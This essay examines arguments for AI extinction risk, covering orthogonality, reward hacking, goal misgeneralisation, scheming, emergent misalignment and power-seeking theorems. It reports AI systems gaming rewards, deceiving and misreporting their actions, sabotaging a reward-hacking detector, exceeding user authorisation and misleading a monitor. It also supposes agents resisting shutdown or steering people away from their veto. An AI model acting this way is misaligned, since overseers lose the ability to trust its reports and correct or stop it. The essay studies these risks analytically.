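Many people feel that anything clever enough to take over the world would also see that paperclips are not worth it. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, describe an unspoken assumption that as AI performs better, its morals improve too. Experience with people gives this assumption some support. Dung, in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (2024), cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few of the twentieth century's great scientists supported the Nazis, with Werner Heisenberg perhaps the most striking exception.

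But those scientists were all human. They had parents and friends, and most could feel pity and shame before they learned any physics. Bostrom illustrates this with the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill, whose personalities seem vastly different even though their brains were nearly identical. A correlation between intelligence and good goals among people may reflect how intelligence affects a creature that already has human feelings. It is weak evidence about a machine that has none, though a machine that learns from human writing might be more like a person.

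The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, explains why the paperclip machine would probably keep its goal even if it stopped to think about it. Suppose it considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It would compare the two goals by the only standard it has, which is the number of paperclips. Switching to ecosystems would mean fewer paperclips, so it would reject that goal even though it understood it.

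The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such a brilliant machine could not rise above its narrow view and adopt a worthier goal. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have had paperclips as its final goal. Its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something better by some deeper measure. This answer works only if a mind can have a fixed, narrow final goal, which is part of what the two men disputed. Häggström admits "a bit of circularity" in his answer.

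Some machines might change their goals for other reasons. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful AI orders the paperclip machine to start caring about ecosystems. If the machine refuses, the stronger AI will destroy it and every paperclip it can find. If it agrees, it will get 10¹⁷ paperclips, a heap the size of Sweden's highest mountain, Kebnekaise, and they will be kept safe for ever. The machine agrees because changing its goal is now the best way to get paperclips, not because it has become wiser about which goals are worth having.

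The same reasoning applies to good goals. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that a true friend does not want to become someone who would hurt you, so a superintelligence that started out friendly would not deliberately stop being so. He added that the system must have a definite top goal, a condition that matters for good and bad goals alike. People have a mix of drives and ideals and often revise one in light of another. A machine with a similar mix might do the same, in which case its starting goals would be a poor guide to its later ones.

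### Müller and Cannon's charge

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon make the same worry more precise in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021). They argue that the case for extinction risk uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. When its supporters say that a superintelligence would escape human control, they mean general intelligence, the kind people have, only more of it. When they say that any intelligence can go with any goal, they mean instrumental intelligence, which serves a given goal without questioning it. If the word changes meaning between the two claims, together they don't show that a superintelligence would end human life.

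Müller and Cannon then apply each sense of intelligence to both parts of the argument. A machine with general intelligence could reflect on its goals, as people do, and might revise them on ethical grounds, so it is no longer obvious that it could be combined with any goal. A machine with only instrumental intelligence is easier to combine with any goal, but today's chess programs are of this kind and are not dangerous, because they deal only with the board. To become dangerous, a program would have to reason about the world beyond the game. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who must keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win a war. They doubt that a machine could think as broadly as the general without ever reflecting on its own goals.

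Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary descendant of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. Supporters of the argument readily suppose that it could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", or that it should kill everyone to improve its chances, but never that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to allow the first two thoughts and rule out the third.

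Häggström replies that a superintelligence could consider any idea that a person can, including the idea that killing people is bad, but considering an idea is different from accepting it. A more intelligent system is less likely to accept that the moon is made of green cheese, because the claim is false. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", then the claim that killing people is bad, other things being equal, is also false, and the machine will reject it. If "bad" means "causes suffering", the machine can agree that killing people is bad and still do it, since its goal is to win at Go.

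Häggström's argument is stronger. A fraudster may understand his victims' sense of right and wrong better than they do and use that understanding to rob them. Similarly, a superintelligence could be better than people at moral reasoning and use the skill only to predict what they will do. This requires no change in the meaning of "intelligence", because understanding ethics is one of the many abilities the machine can use to pursue its goal. Müller and Cannon are right that supporters often mistakenly describe the machine as unable to reflect. They also accept that instrumental AI could cause great damage if people designed or used it badly, and they end by saying that they may be wrong and that the risk deserves study.

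Their objection would succeed if "bad" had a meaning that did not depend on anyone's goals and that no intelligent being could understand without caring. Some philosophers think it does.

### Moral truth

This reply to the orthogonality thesis requires three claims to be true together. Objective moral facts must exist (moral realism), any sufficiently intelligent being must be able to discover them, and anyone who knows them must be moved to act on them (moral internalism). Häggström calls the combination a "Tall Order" because philosophers dispute every part of it. He grants that if all three claims hold in the form required, most of his case for a machine that persists in making paperclips fails.

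Bostrom thinks that the thesis could survive even then. Moral facts might move everyone who fully understood them, but understanding them might take some ability that a machine superb at planning could lack. This saves the thesis partly by definition, since Bostrom counts only skill at planning as intelligence. The reply still matters in practice, because a superintelligence need only surpass people in nearly all cognitive work and so could fail to understand morality. That failure would not make it less able to design weapons or deceive its makers. Dung goes further and argues that anyone who relies on internalism here has misunderstood what it implies.

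Even a machine that found the moral truth and obeyed it might not spare people. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers the possibility that the correct morality is to produce as much pleasure as possible. Human brains are an inefficient way to do that, so a perfectly moral machine might convert them, along with everything else, into whatever arrangement of matter feels the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which people would keep the Milky Way and the rest of the accessible universe would be used to produce pleasure. But if moral facts bound the machine, it might have no reason to accept the compromise. Müller and Cannon themselves think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, though they do not endorse that view. Anyone who relies on moral truth to protect people must therefore make a fourth assumption, that the truth favours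 human survival.

Some positions fall between a single true morality and complete freedom in final goals. Stuart Armstrong, who has defended the orthogonality thesis, suggested to Häggström that reflection might lead each machine towards one of a limited set of final goals, depending on its starting goal. Developers would then have less choice than the thesis implies, but they would still have to pick a starting goal that led to a final goal compatible with human life.

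### Petersen's case for ethical machines

Petersen tries to show that a superintelligence might become ethical without assuming that moral facts exist, using mostly ideas that Bostrom already accepts. Nobody can write out a complicated goal in full, as the questions about staples and tiny clips show, so the machine must learn the details. But learning needs a standard of correctness, and whatever standard the machine used would seem to be its real final goal. Petersen proposes coherence as the solution. A person deciding what she wants from life adjusts her aims, plans and beliefs until they fit together, and treats none of them as beyond question. A machine could work out its goal in the same way.

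Its plans would also have to fit together over time. In the philosopher Sharon Street's version of Parfit's Tuesday case, a character called Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on the anaesthetic. She knows that when the day comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to consider hiring thugs to drag her there. Petersen concludes from this conflict between her present and future selves that a coherent agent must cooperate with its future selves. Software can copy and rewrite itself, so there is no sharp line between its future selves and its descendants, and the machine must also take account of its descendants' goals. Petersen then extends the connection back to the machine's designers. The machine is itself a descendant of their plans, so their intentions are part of what it is trying to work out, and their goals are connected to other people's. A machine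 that tried to make all those goals cohere would be doing something very close to ethics.

The argument's weakest step is the one backwards, from successors to predecessors. A paperclip machine has a reason to help its successors, because they will make paperclips, but no such reason to serve its predecessors, who wanted something else. Children often learn exactly what their parents hoped they would become and then do something different, without being incoherent. Coherence alone doesn't produce kindness. Petersen himself cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly consistent Caligula whose aim is to maximize suffering.

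Petersen also concedes an exception for goals simple enough to specify in advance. If engineers could define a paperclip by its alloy, shape and size, and a machine with that goal could become superintelligent, "we would still be in serious trouble". He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%, which would make the second premise about 70% likely.

His 70% figure covers every case in which intelligence alone does not make a machine good. That includes cases in which its makers succeed in giving it good goals by other means, so the figure does not show how likely a superintelligence is to have bad goals. The orthogonality thesis implies that a machine clever enough to be dangerous need not be good, but it does not show how likely the makers are to fail.

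## Whether training produces the goals its makers intend

The developers of a modern AI system set up a neural network, which is a very large set of adjustable numbers, and a training procedure that scores the network's outputs and adjusts the numbers towards whatever would have scored better. A language model spends the first and longest stage of training learning to predict the next word of human text. In later stages it learns by reinforcement, which means that it attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a score called the reward. The resulting system may be very capable, but nobody writes its goals into it at any stage.

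The third premise is that training may fail to give an AI concern for people. Developers may reward the wrong thing. Even if they reward the right thing, the system may pursue a different goal because doing so earned just as much reward during training.

### Rewarding the wrong thing

King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and he starved because the wish made no exception for food. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has often used this story to explain what can go wrong with AI. In *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) writes that a system whose objective depends on only some of the things it can affect will often push the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those, "the solution found may be highly undesirable".

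OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (December 2016) describes an early laboratory case, in which an agent learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Human players understand the goal as finishing the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

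The boat that went in circles is a standard example of reward hacking, in which a system scores well on the measure used in training or testing without doing what that measure was meant to track. Its behavior was harmless because anyone watching could see the problem and change the scoring. Reward hacking is more worrying when the failure is hard to see, or when the system can stop people from correcting it.

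Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, concludes that giving machines fixed objectives is a mistake. He proposes that they start out uncertain about what people want and learn it from what people do. Such a machine has a reason to let someone switch it off, because the attempt is evidence that it has misunderstood what people want. One remaining problem Russell lists is that people often act against their own preferences, so a machine that watched someone lose at chess might conclude that she wanted to lose. Another is that preferences change, and a machine might mould them into ones that are easier to satisfy. The proposal also requires a different kind of AI, while companies continue to train systems to earn rewards.

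### How much a partial objective can cost

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out mathematically when leaving something out of an objective does serious damage. Suppose an island has 100 hectares, with *a* hectares of factories and *b* hectares of farms, so *a* + *b* = 100. The islanders value both, and the true value of a division of the land is ln *a* + ln *b*. The natural logarithm, ln, rises by the same amount each time a quantity doubles, so the eleventh hectare of farmland is worth much more than the ninety-first. The islanders tell a machine to maximize *a* and forget to mention farms.

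| Factories (*a*) | Farms (*b*) | True value (ln *a* + ln *b*) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 6.80 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.82 |
| 90 | 10 | 6.80 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.60 |
| 99.9 | 0.1 | 2.30 |

If the island starts with 10 hectares of factories, the machine looks like a success at first, because each hectare it converts makes the islanders better off until factories cover 50 hectares. At 90 hectares, they are back where they began. The last step in the table adds less than 1% to the factories but lowers true value by 2.30, more than twice what the islanders gained between 10 and 50 hectares. Each time the machine cuts the remaining farmland to a tenth, true value falls by another 2.30, with no lower limit.

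This result depends on several assumptions. Factories and farms must compete for the same land, and each must bring diminishing returns. If the true value were *a* + *b*, every division would be worth 100 and the machine would do no harm. Whatever the objective leaves out must also be able to fall very low. A rule protecting ten hectares of farmland would have kept the value from falling below 6.80. The machine must also maximize its objective fully, without anyone changing that objective in the meantime.

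Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version for any number of things that people value. Roughly, they assume that changing the world far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable, and that something the objective omits can fall far enough. Pursuing the objective then eventually pushes people's welfare below any given level. Most of these conditions fit human survival fairly well, since people need land, water and air that have other uses, and no number of factories makes up for having no food.

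The condition that nobody changes the objective is the doubtful one, since developers routinely revise theirs. In the example, the islanders could tell the machine to stop at 50 hectares. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regular revision can keep making people better off, provided that the machine wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and does not interfere when they change its objective. An ordinary program easily meets the last two conditions, but a superintelligence might meet neither.

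*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends the model to an agent that cares about every attribute of the world that people care about, and finds that optimizing the agent's objective can still end in catastrophe under some conditions. It also gives a simple example in which the outcome the agent rates highest is the one people rate lowest. When the agent optimizes weakly, the results follow no clear pattern. Only strong optimization leads to the worst outcome, so tests of a weak system could give little warning.

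### Rewarding the right thing and getting another goal

Training an AI on the correct objective does not guarantee that it will learn the intended goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first laboratory demonstrations of this. One used CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent was rewarded only for reaching the coin, which was exactly what the researchers wanted it to do. But in every training level the coin was at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and went to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles competently. In training, "go right" and "get the coin" had earned the same reward, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

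Researchers use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where a system keeps its skills in new situations but pursues a different goal from the one its trainers intended. A system that lost its skills as well would be safer. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that learned to earn rewards for visiting coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent followed that one too and kept collecting penalties, although it could see them. It did worse than an agent moving at random, which would have scored about zero.

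In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which needed a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting them always made sense. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the agent routinely collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, though the extra keys earned it nothing. It had learned to pursue keys for their own sake, even though they were useful only for opening chests.

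The same kind of error occurs in language models. Shah and colleagues showed Gopher, a large model from the AI company DeepMind, ten worked examples of sums with two unknowns, in which the computer asked the user for the missing values and then answered. When Gopher was then given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it replied "What's 6?"

The failure in CoinRun also has an easy remedy. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a different learning method also produced an agent that pursued the coin, even though it received no information about rewards in the new levels. The study's ordinary agent reached displaced coins only 3.6 percentage points more often than a baseline agent, which got them 55.5% of the time by running through the level.

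These remedies worked because the researchers knew which two goals they had to tell apart. For a superintelligence, the two goals that matter are caring about people and behaving well as long as people are in control. A system with either goal would earn the same reward whenever people are in control, which includes all of training. To tell which goal a system has, developers would have to give it a convincing but fake opportunity to take over and see what it did. That gets harder as the system becomes better than the developers at spotting fakes.

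### Grown, not designed

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made training the centre of their case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that companies grow AI systems rather than craft them. Engineers understand the procedure that adjusts the billions of numbers in a system, but not the resulting numbers, so they cannot read the system's goals in them or write in better ones. Training acts only on behaviour, and many different drives would produce good behaviour in training. They conclude that a powerful system will end up with strange preferences that nobody chose, and that the best way to satisfy them will not involve keeping people alive.

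Their main analogy is evolution. Natural selection "trained" our ancestors on a single measure, how many copies of their genes they passed on. It produced creatures that like sweet food and sex, which went along with having descendants at the time, rather than creatures that care about copying genes. Once people had the technology, they invented contraception and calorie-free sweeteners. Langosco and colleagues draw the same comparison, more cautiously, to illustrate how simpler goals replace a demanding one that they usually accompany.

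Critics of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* object to its method as much as its conclusion. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* argues that Yudkowsky and Soares use extended metaphors where they need premises, and offer no theory that data could refute. Their analogy between evolution and AI training is certainly loose. Natural selection could not inspect a human brain, choose what a child learned or withdraw a faulty version, whereas AI developers do all these things, however imperfectly. Developers also have some influence over what a system pursues. Today's assistants mostly try to be helpful because companies trained them to.

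Nobody can choose a system's goals exactly or check afterwards which goals it has, and this remaining part of the claim is hard to dispute. Whether it leads to extinction depends on how close to right the goals have to be. Yudkowsky and Soares think almost any error is fatal once the system is powerful enough. Someone who thinks a roughly decent superintelligence would leave people room to live can agree with them about training but reject their conclusion.

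Other critics reply that language models already understand human values. Older warnings often described a machine that does something monstrous because nobody could specify what people meant. The researcher Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that GPT-4 had made this worry look much less serious. When asked whether killing all the patients would be an acceptable way to eliminate cancer, GPT-4 answers no, as a decent person would. On this view, developers don't need a complete list of values, because they can use a model's judgement to score what other systems do.

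Yudkowsky and his allies answered that they had always expected a superintelligence to understand what people value, but doubted that it would care. That distinction, familiar from the orthogonality thesis, is sound, but it doesn't fully answer Barnett's point about what developers can now reward. If a model can recognize a monstrous plan, developers can penalize such plans, which makes them less likely to reward the wrong thing. This doesn't stop a system from learning the wrong goal from the right rewards. A system that searches hard enough may also find plans that the judging model mistakenly rates highly.

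### Counting goals

Many defenders of the third premise also use a counting argument. *Counting arguments in AI safety* gives the general form. If we draw from a space with many more Xs than Ys, and have no strong reason to expect a Y, we will probably get an X. Applied to AI, the argument is that few conceivable goals are compatible with human survival, and that although training narrows the range, most goals that fit the training data are still bad.

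The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied this argument to scheming, which is behaving well in order to gain power later. An honest system needs fairly specific goals to do well in training, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because almost any such goal gives it a reason to behave well until it has the chance to act. So there are more possible schemers than possible honest systems that do well in training. Carlsmith prefers what he calls a hazy version of the argument, which is that there seem to be many ways for a model to end up a schemer, so the possibility should be taken seriously unless someone can explain why training would avoid it.

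Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope attack both versions in AI Optimists' *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They begin with a parody that applies the same reasoning to a network researchers trained to add pairs of four-digit numbers, using 992 examples out of 100 million possible pairs. There are 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to answer the remaining problems is 19,999 multiplied by itself almost 100 million times. Nearly all of those ways are wrong. By the logic of counting, the network should have memorized its examples and failed at everything else, but networks trained like this do learn to add.

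Belrose and Pope cite an experiment showing that bad networks can be built. Researchers deliberately trained networks to get the training examples right and new ones wrong, and those networks did no better than chance on new examples. Ordinary training found none of these bad networks, though many lay close to the good one it did find, which got 98.5% right. Belrose and Pope think counting arguments go wrong by treating every possibility as equally likely, when training strongly favours some networks over others.

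They also doubt that a trained system contains a separate "goal" that could be anything. They see a goal as a summary of behaviour, which training shapes directly. In one of their examples, a hospital program generates many plans for an operation and picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. Given enough plans to choose from, it might tell the staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate, which would make it useless but would not involve plotting to blackmail the hospital.

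Belrose and Pope are right to reject the strict counting argument, because the number of possible bad goals doesn't show how often training produces them. But the example of learning to add favours their case, because the new sums were the same kind of problem as the old ones. The CoinRun agent would also have passed any test in which the coin lay on the right. Belrose and Pope cite research showing that good results often carry over to tests fairly different from the training, but a chance to seize power may differ from anything in training by more than those tests did.

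A weaker form of Carlsmith's hazy counting argument still holds. Training data do not determine which goal a system learns, so the result depends on which goals the training method tends to produce. Belrose and Pope think it tends not to produce schemers, partly because networks tend to learn responses that change little when the input changes little, while a schemer would have to change its behaviour completely on a subtle cue. This is a reasonable guess, but only experiments on trained systems can test it.

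### What trained models have done

In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a request for computer code with code containing security holes, without mentioning them. They then asked the model about unrelated topics. On a selected set of open-ended questions, it gave disturbing answers about 20% of the time, such as that AIs should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o never did. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up paper, notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and one other model. The effect did not appear when the code was secure, or when the examples presented insecure code as teaching material.

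The teaching comparison is the most informative part of the experiment because insecure code alone did not corrupt the model. The model seems to have learned something about the sort of assistant that would slip bad code to a user. This supports the third premise, since a narrow fault in the training data had effects that nobody had asked for. It is also somewhat encouraging, since good conduct might spread from one area to others in the same way. It is unclear how far either lesson applies to a superintelligence, because these models revealed the problem when asked simple questions, and a system able to plan a takeover would have strong reason to hide it.

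Anthropic showed in November 2025 that something similar can begin with reward hacking. Its researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, such as making a program quit early so that it appears to pass. They then trained the model on real programming tasks of the kind Anthropic uses for its products, which they knew were vulnerable to these tricks. The model learned to cheat. At the same point, its behavior became worse in ways that nobody had rewarded, including pretending to share its makers' aims and cooperating with malicious users. When the researchers asked it to work on a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

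Ordinary safety training made the model behave well in tests that resembled a chat, but the model still misbehaved in some tasks where it acted on its own. The researchers got better results by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The model still cheated, but the cheating no longer led to general misconduct.

In the Anthropic experiment, a flaw in the rewards led to bad goals, so the two ways training can miss what its makers intend are not independent. More capable systems will find more loopholes, including ones their makers have not noticed, and the experiment suggests that the harm can spread beyond the task. But the researchers had taught the model the tricks and picked the tasks, so the experiment does not show how often this happens by accident. Developers who had tested the model only in chat would have thought the problem solved.

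In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, over safety concerns about behavior that nobody had meant to train into it. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, did not always disclose accurately what it had done, and tended to go beyond what users had authorized without asking them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had also become better at finishing difficult tasks instead of giving up early, and Jain said it was hard to get a model to push through obstacles and still stay within its limits.

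Astra's case is evidence that a more capable model can be worse aligned than its predecessor, even at a company that is trying to prevent it. The size of the problem is hard to judge, because Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that the model did worse in two safety evaluations but that nobody had said which. Defenders of current methods can fairly point out that the tests caught the fault before the model reached the public. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI intended to look for the cause, keep the same underlying model and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour. This approach is sensible as long as the tests reveal what a model is doing. Misreporting its own actions is the fault most likely to make those tests fail, especially if the model is cleverer than its testers.

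### Whether AI can do the correcting

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the best recent evidence that developers can remove bad behaviour. In the study, AI agents looked for ways to reduce ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong), power seeking and reward hacking. For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods and tested them on small open models. Each attempt used about half an hour of training on one chip. A separate program scored the results and disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

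The best methods reduced all ten failures. The improvement held up on a test that the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. It also appeared in nearly all the simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method. The researchers covered seven of the failures, and the agents beat the researchers' best idea on every one, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts.

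In a test closer to the case that matters, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly less capable model, spend about 60 hours working on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. Using only about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 raised that version's score on a behavioural audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full training.

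If each generation of AI can align a slightly stronger one, people might never have to align a superintelligence directly. This is the most hopeful answer to the third premise, and Chen and colleagues have shown that a small version of one step can work. They did not check whether the gains survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is where problems began in Anthropic's experiment. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of those were resubmissions of an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight the agent tried to mislead the program that reviewed its plans. The monitors caught these, though Chen and colleagues note that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

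More important, they chose failures that researchers already know how to measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much of alignment research lacks such measures. It describes how AI systems doing this research, even if entirely honest, could produce convincing work with errors that neither they nor the people checking them notice. Everyone would then believe that the next system was safe when it was not. A benchmark protects against this when it measures what matters. Reasonable benchmarks exist for deception by a small model under pressure, but nobody has one for how a system would treat people once it no longer needed their approval.

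## Why different goals may lead to the same search for power

The fourth premise is that most final goals would give a superintelligence reasons to gain power and prevent people from stopping it. The argument needs this premise because a superintelligence with a strange goal might otherwise leave people alone. If its only goal were to calculate pi, for example, it could do so on the computers it already had.

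Omohundro began his 2008 paper with a chess-playing robot. In a passage quoted in *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026), he predicts that without special precautions the robot will resist attempts to turn it off, try to copy itself onto other machines, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Nobody programs these tendencies into the robot. Omohundro thought they came from the nature of systems that pursue goals.

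In Bostrom's version, the instrumental convergence thesis, certain things would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations. He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. He lists survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

### How the shared goals follow

Russell uses a robot that fetches coffee to explain why a machine would have reason to survive. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes his line "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". Suppose the robot cares only about delivering one cup, and there is a 2% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. If it could remove that risk without hindering the delivery, it would, because its chance of success would rise from 98% to 100%. It would need no fear of death to do this,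 since being switched off would stop the delivery just as a locked door would.

The incentive to survive can be weak. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* points out that survival helps the robot in the same example only until the coffee arrives. A system whose goal is to maximize a company's profits over fifty years would have a reason to survive for fifty years, and much more to gain from removing threats.

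Even modest goals can be unsafe. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines a machine that has to make exactly one million paperclips. It can never be completely certain that it has counted correctly, so if it maximizes its probability of success, it may go on using resources to check. A machine that stopped once it was 99% sure would not have this problem.

An agent also has a reason to keep its goals, as Häggström's example of the paperclip machine and the ecosystems showed. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, object that rationality doesn't require this, because an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it and so isn't failing to take the means to any goal it has. They may be right that such an agent makes no mistake. But the machine still has its paperclip goal when it decides whether to change it. If it chooses by predicting how many paperclips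 each option will yield, it will usually keep that goal, whether or not rationality demands it.

Resources such as money, energy and computers are useful for many purposes. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky suggested that a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, might take over the earth's resources to build more computers. Better thinking and better technology are also widely useful, because they let an agent get more from the resources it has. Information is an especially clear example. Tarsney notes that free information can't make an agent's options worse, because the agent can always ignore it and act as it would have anyway. I. J. Good proved a closely related theorem in the 1960s.

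People can obstruct any of these goals because they can switch a system off, retrain it or deny it resources. Clark calls their power to overrule it a veto. He argues that if a capable agent regards its goal as settled and sees no value in correction, the veto lowers its expected success. This can apply even to an agent with a benevolent goal. A system whose goal was human flourishing would have no reason to kill people, but it might manage them so that they never used their veto.

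Clark does not claim that such an agent must attack anyone. It might instead reduce the chance of a veto by obeying people or making itself indispensable, depending on the disadvantages of each option. His argument also does not cover the machines Russell proposes, which are uncertain what people want and so have a reason to let people keep the veto.

### Whether a drive to dominate comes from evolution

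LeCun and the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker think that warnings of this kind confuse intelligence with the urge to dominate, which evolved in some animals. In many social species, high rank brought food and mates, so natural selection favoured individuals that sought it. Pinker has complained that stories about AI takeover project the psychology of an alpha male onto intelligence in general. LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Scientific American* in 2019 that AI systems did not evolve by competing for survival, so they have no reason to want to dominate unless someone builds that desire into them.

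Russell answered LeCun in an online debate soon afterwards. He described a simple mathematical world in which a robot earns reward only for fetching coffee, a person might switch it off, and the robot can press a button that disables the person. The robot's best plan for getting the coffee includes pressing the button, even if it has no hatred or survival instinct.

LeCun replied that nobody sensible would give a powerful machine such an objective without safeguards, and that designers could add penalties for harming people and correct mistakes as they found them. This is a better objection than the one about evolution. Russell's example shows that an agent can have a reason to seek power without inheriting a desire for it, but that reason disappears if the robot cares enough about the person it would disable. The third premise concerns whether designers can reliably make it care.

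*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* objects to the picture of an agent as a "unitary optimizer", with one overriding goal that determines everything else it wants. An agent with many goals has to compromise between them, and a language model generates its answers partly at random from plausible continuations of a conversation. This is a good reason not to treat a chatbot as a paperclip maximizer, but it is less reassuring about agents that companies train to complete long tasks, because such training rewards persistence. Having several goals also doesn't remove the incentive to seek power, since money may help with all of them. Having several goals reduces the danger most if one of them is to avoid hurting people.

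### A theorem about keeping options open

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021), Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to replace intuitions about power with mathematics. They studied simplified worlds in which an agent moves from state to state and collects a reward that depends on its state. An optimal policy is a way of behaving that collects as much reward as possible. In his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner says that optimal policies "tend to" take an action if it is optimal for most reward functions, which are the possible ways of assigning rewards to states.

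For example, suppose an agent can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. We don't know how much it values each outcome, so we draw the four values independently from the same continuous distribution, which makes the probability of a tie zero. Each outcome is equally likely to be the best, and three of the four require staying on, so staying on is best with probability 3/4. If staying on offered 999 outcomes instead of three, the probability would be 99.9%.

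The theorem compares different ways of assigning the same values. Suppose the agent values shutdown at 10 and the other outcomes at 3, 2 and 0, so it prefers to shut down. There are 24 ways to distribute those four numbers among the four outcomes, and in 18 of them the 10 goes to an outcome that requires staying on. Turner and colleagues extended this reasoning to worlds with many steps. Roughly, if the possibilities that follow one action include a relabelled copy of those that follow another, at least as many arrangements of the values favour the first action as favour the second.

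This describes the set of possible goals, but training does not pick goals from that set at random. The probability in the small case depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Assumption about the agent's values | Probability that staying on is best |
|---|---|
| All four values are independent draws from the same distribution | 75% |
| The three outcomes of staying on always have the same value as one another, and that value and the value of shutdown are independent draws | 50% |
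| All four values are independent draws, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and staying on costs 0.5 | 27% |
| Training makes shutdown best in 90% of cases and leaves the values random in the other 10% | 7.5% |

The last figure, 7.5%, is the 10% chance that training fails multiplied by the 3/4 chance that the agent then prefers to stay on. If the agent always preferred to stay on when training failed, the figure would be 10%. Giving the agent 999 outcomes to choose from would raise 7.5% only to 9.99%, because the result now depends far more on how often training succeeds than on how many options the agent has. A 7.5% chance that a superintelligence would rather stay on when its makers want to shut it down would still be alarming, but most of that estimate comes from the assumption about training and very little from the theorem.

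The 50% case shows that counting outcomes can mislead. Three rooms in which an agent does nothing may count as three outcomes in a model, but if the agent sees no difference between them, they give it no more reason to stay on than one room would. The 27% case shows that an agent may prefer what it could do by staying on and still find that the drawbacks of resisting shutdown outweigh the benefits.

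Turner later joined the critics of how people used this work. Turner and Tadepalli's 2022 paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, acknowledged that trained agents need not be even approximately optimal and extended the result to other kinds of decision-making. Clark notes that the extended result still describes tendencies across many possible goals and doesn't predict what any particular agent will do.

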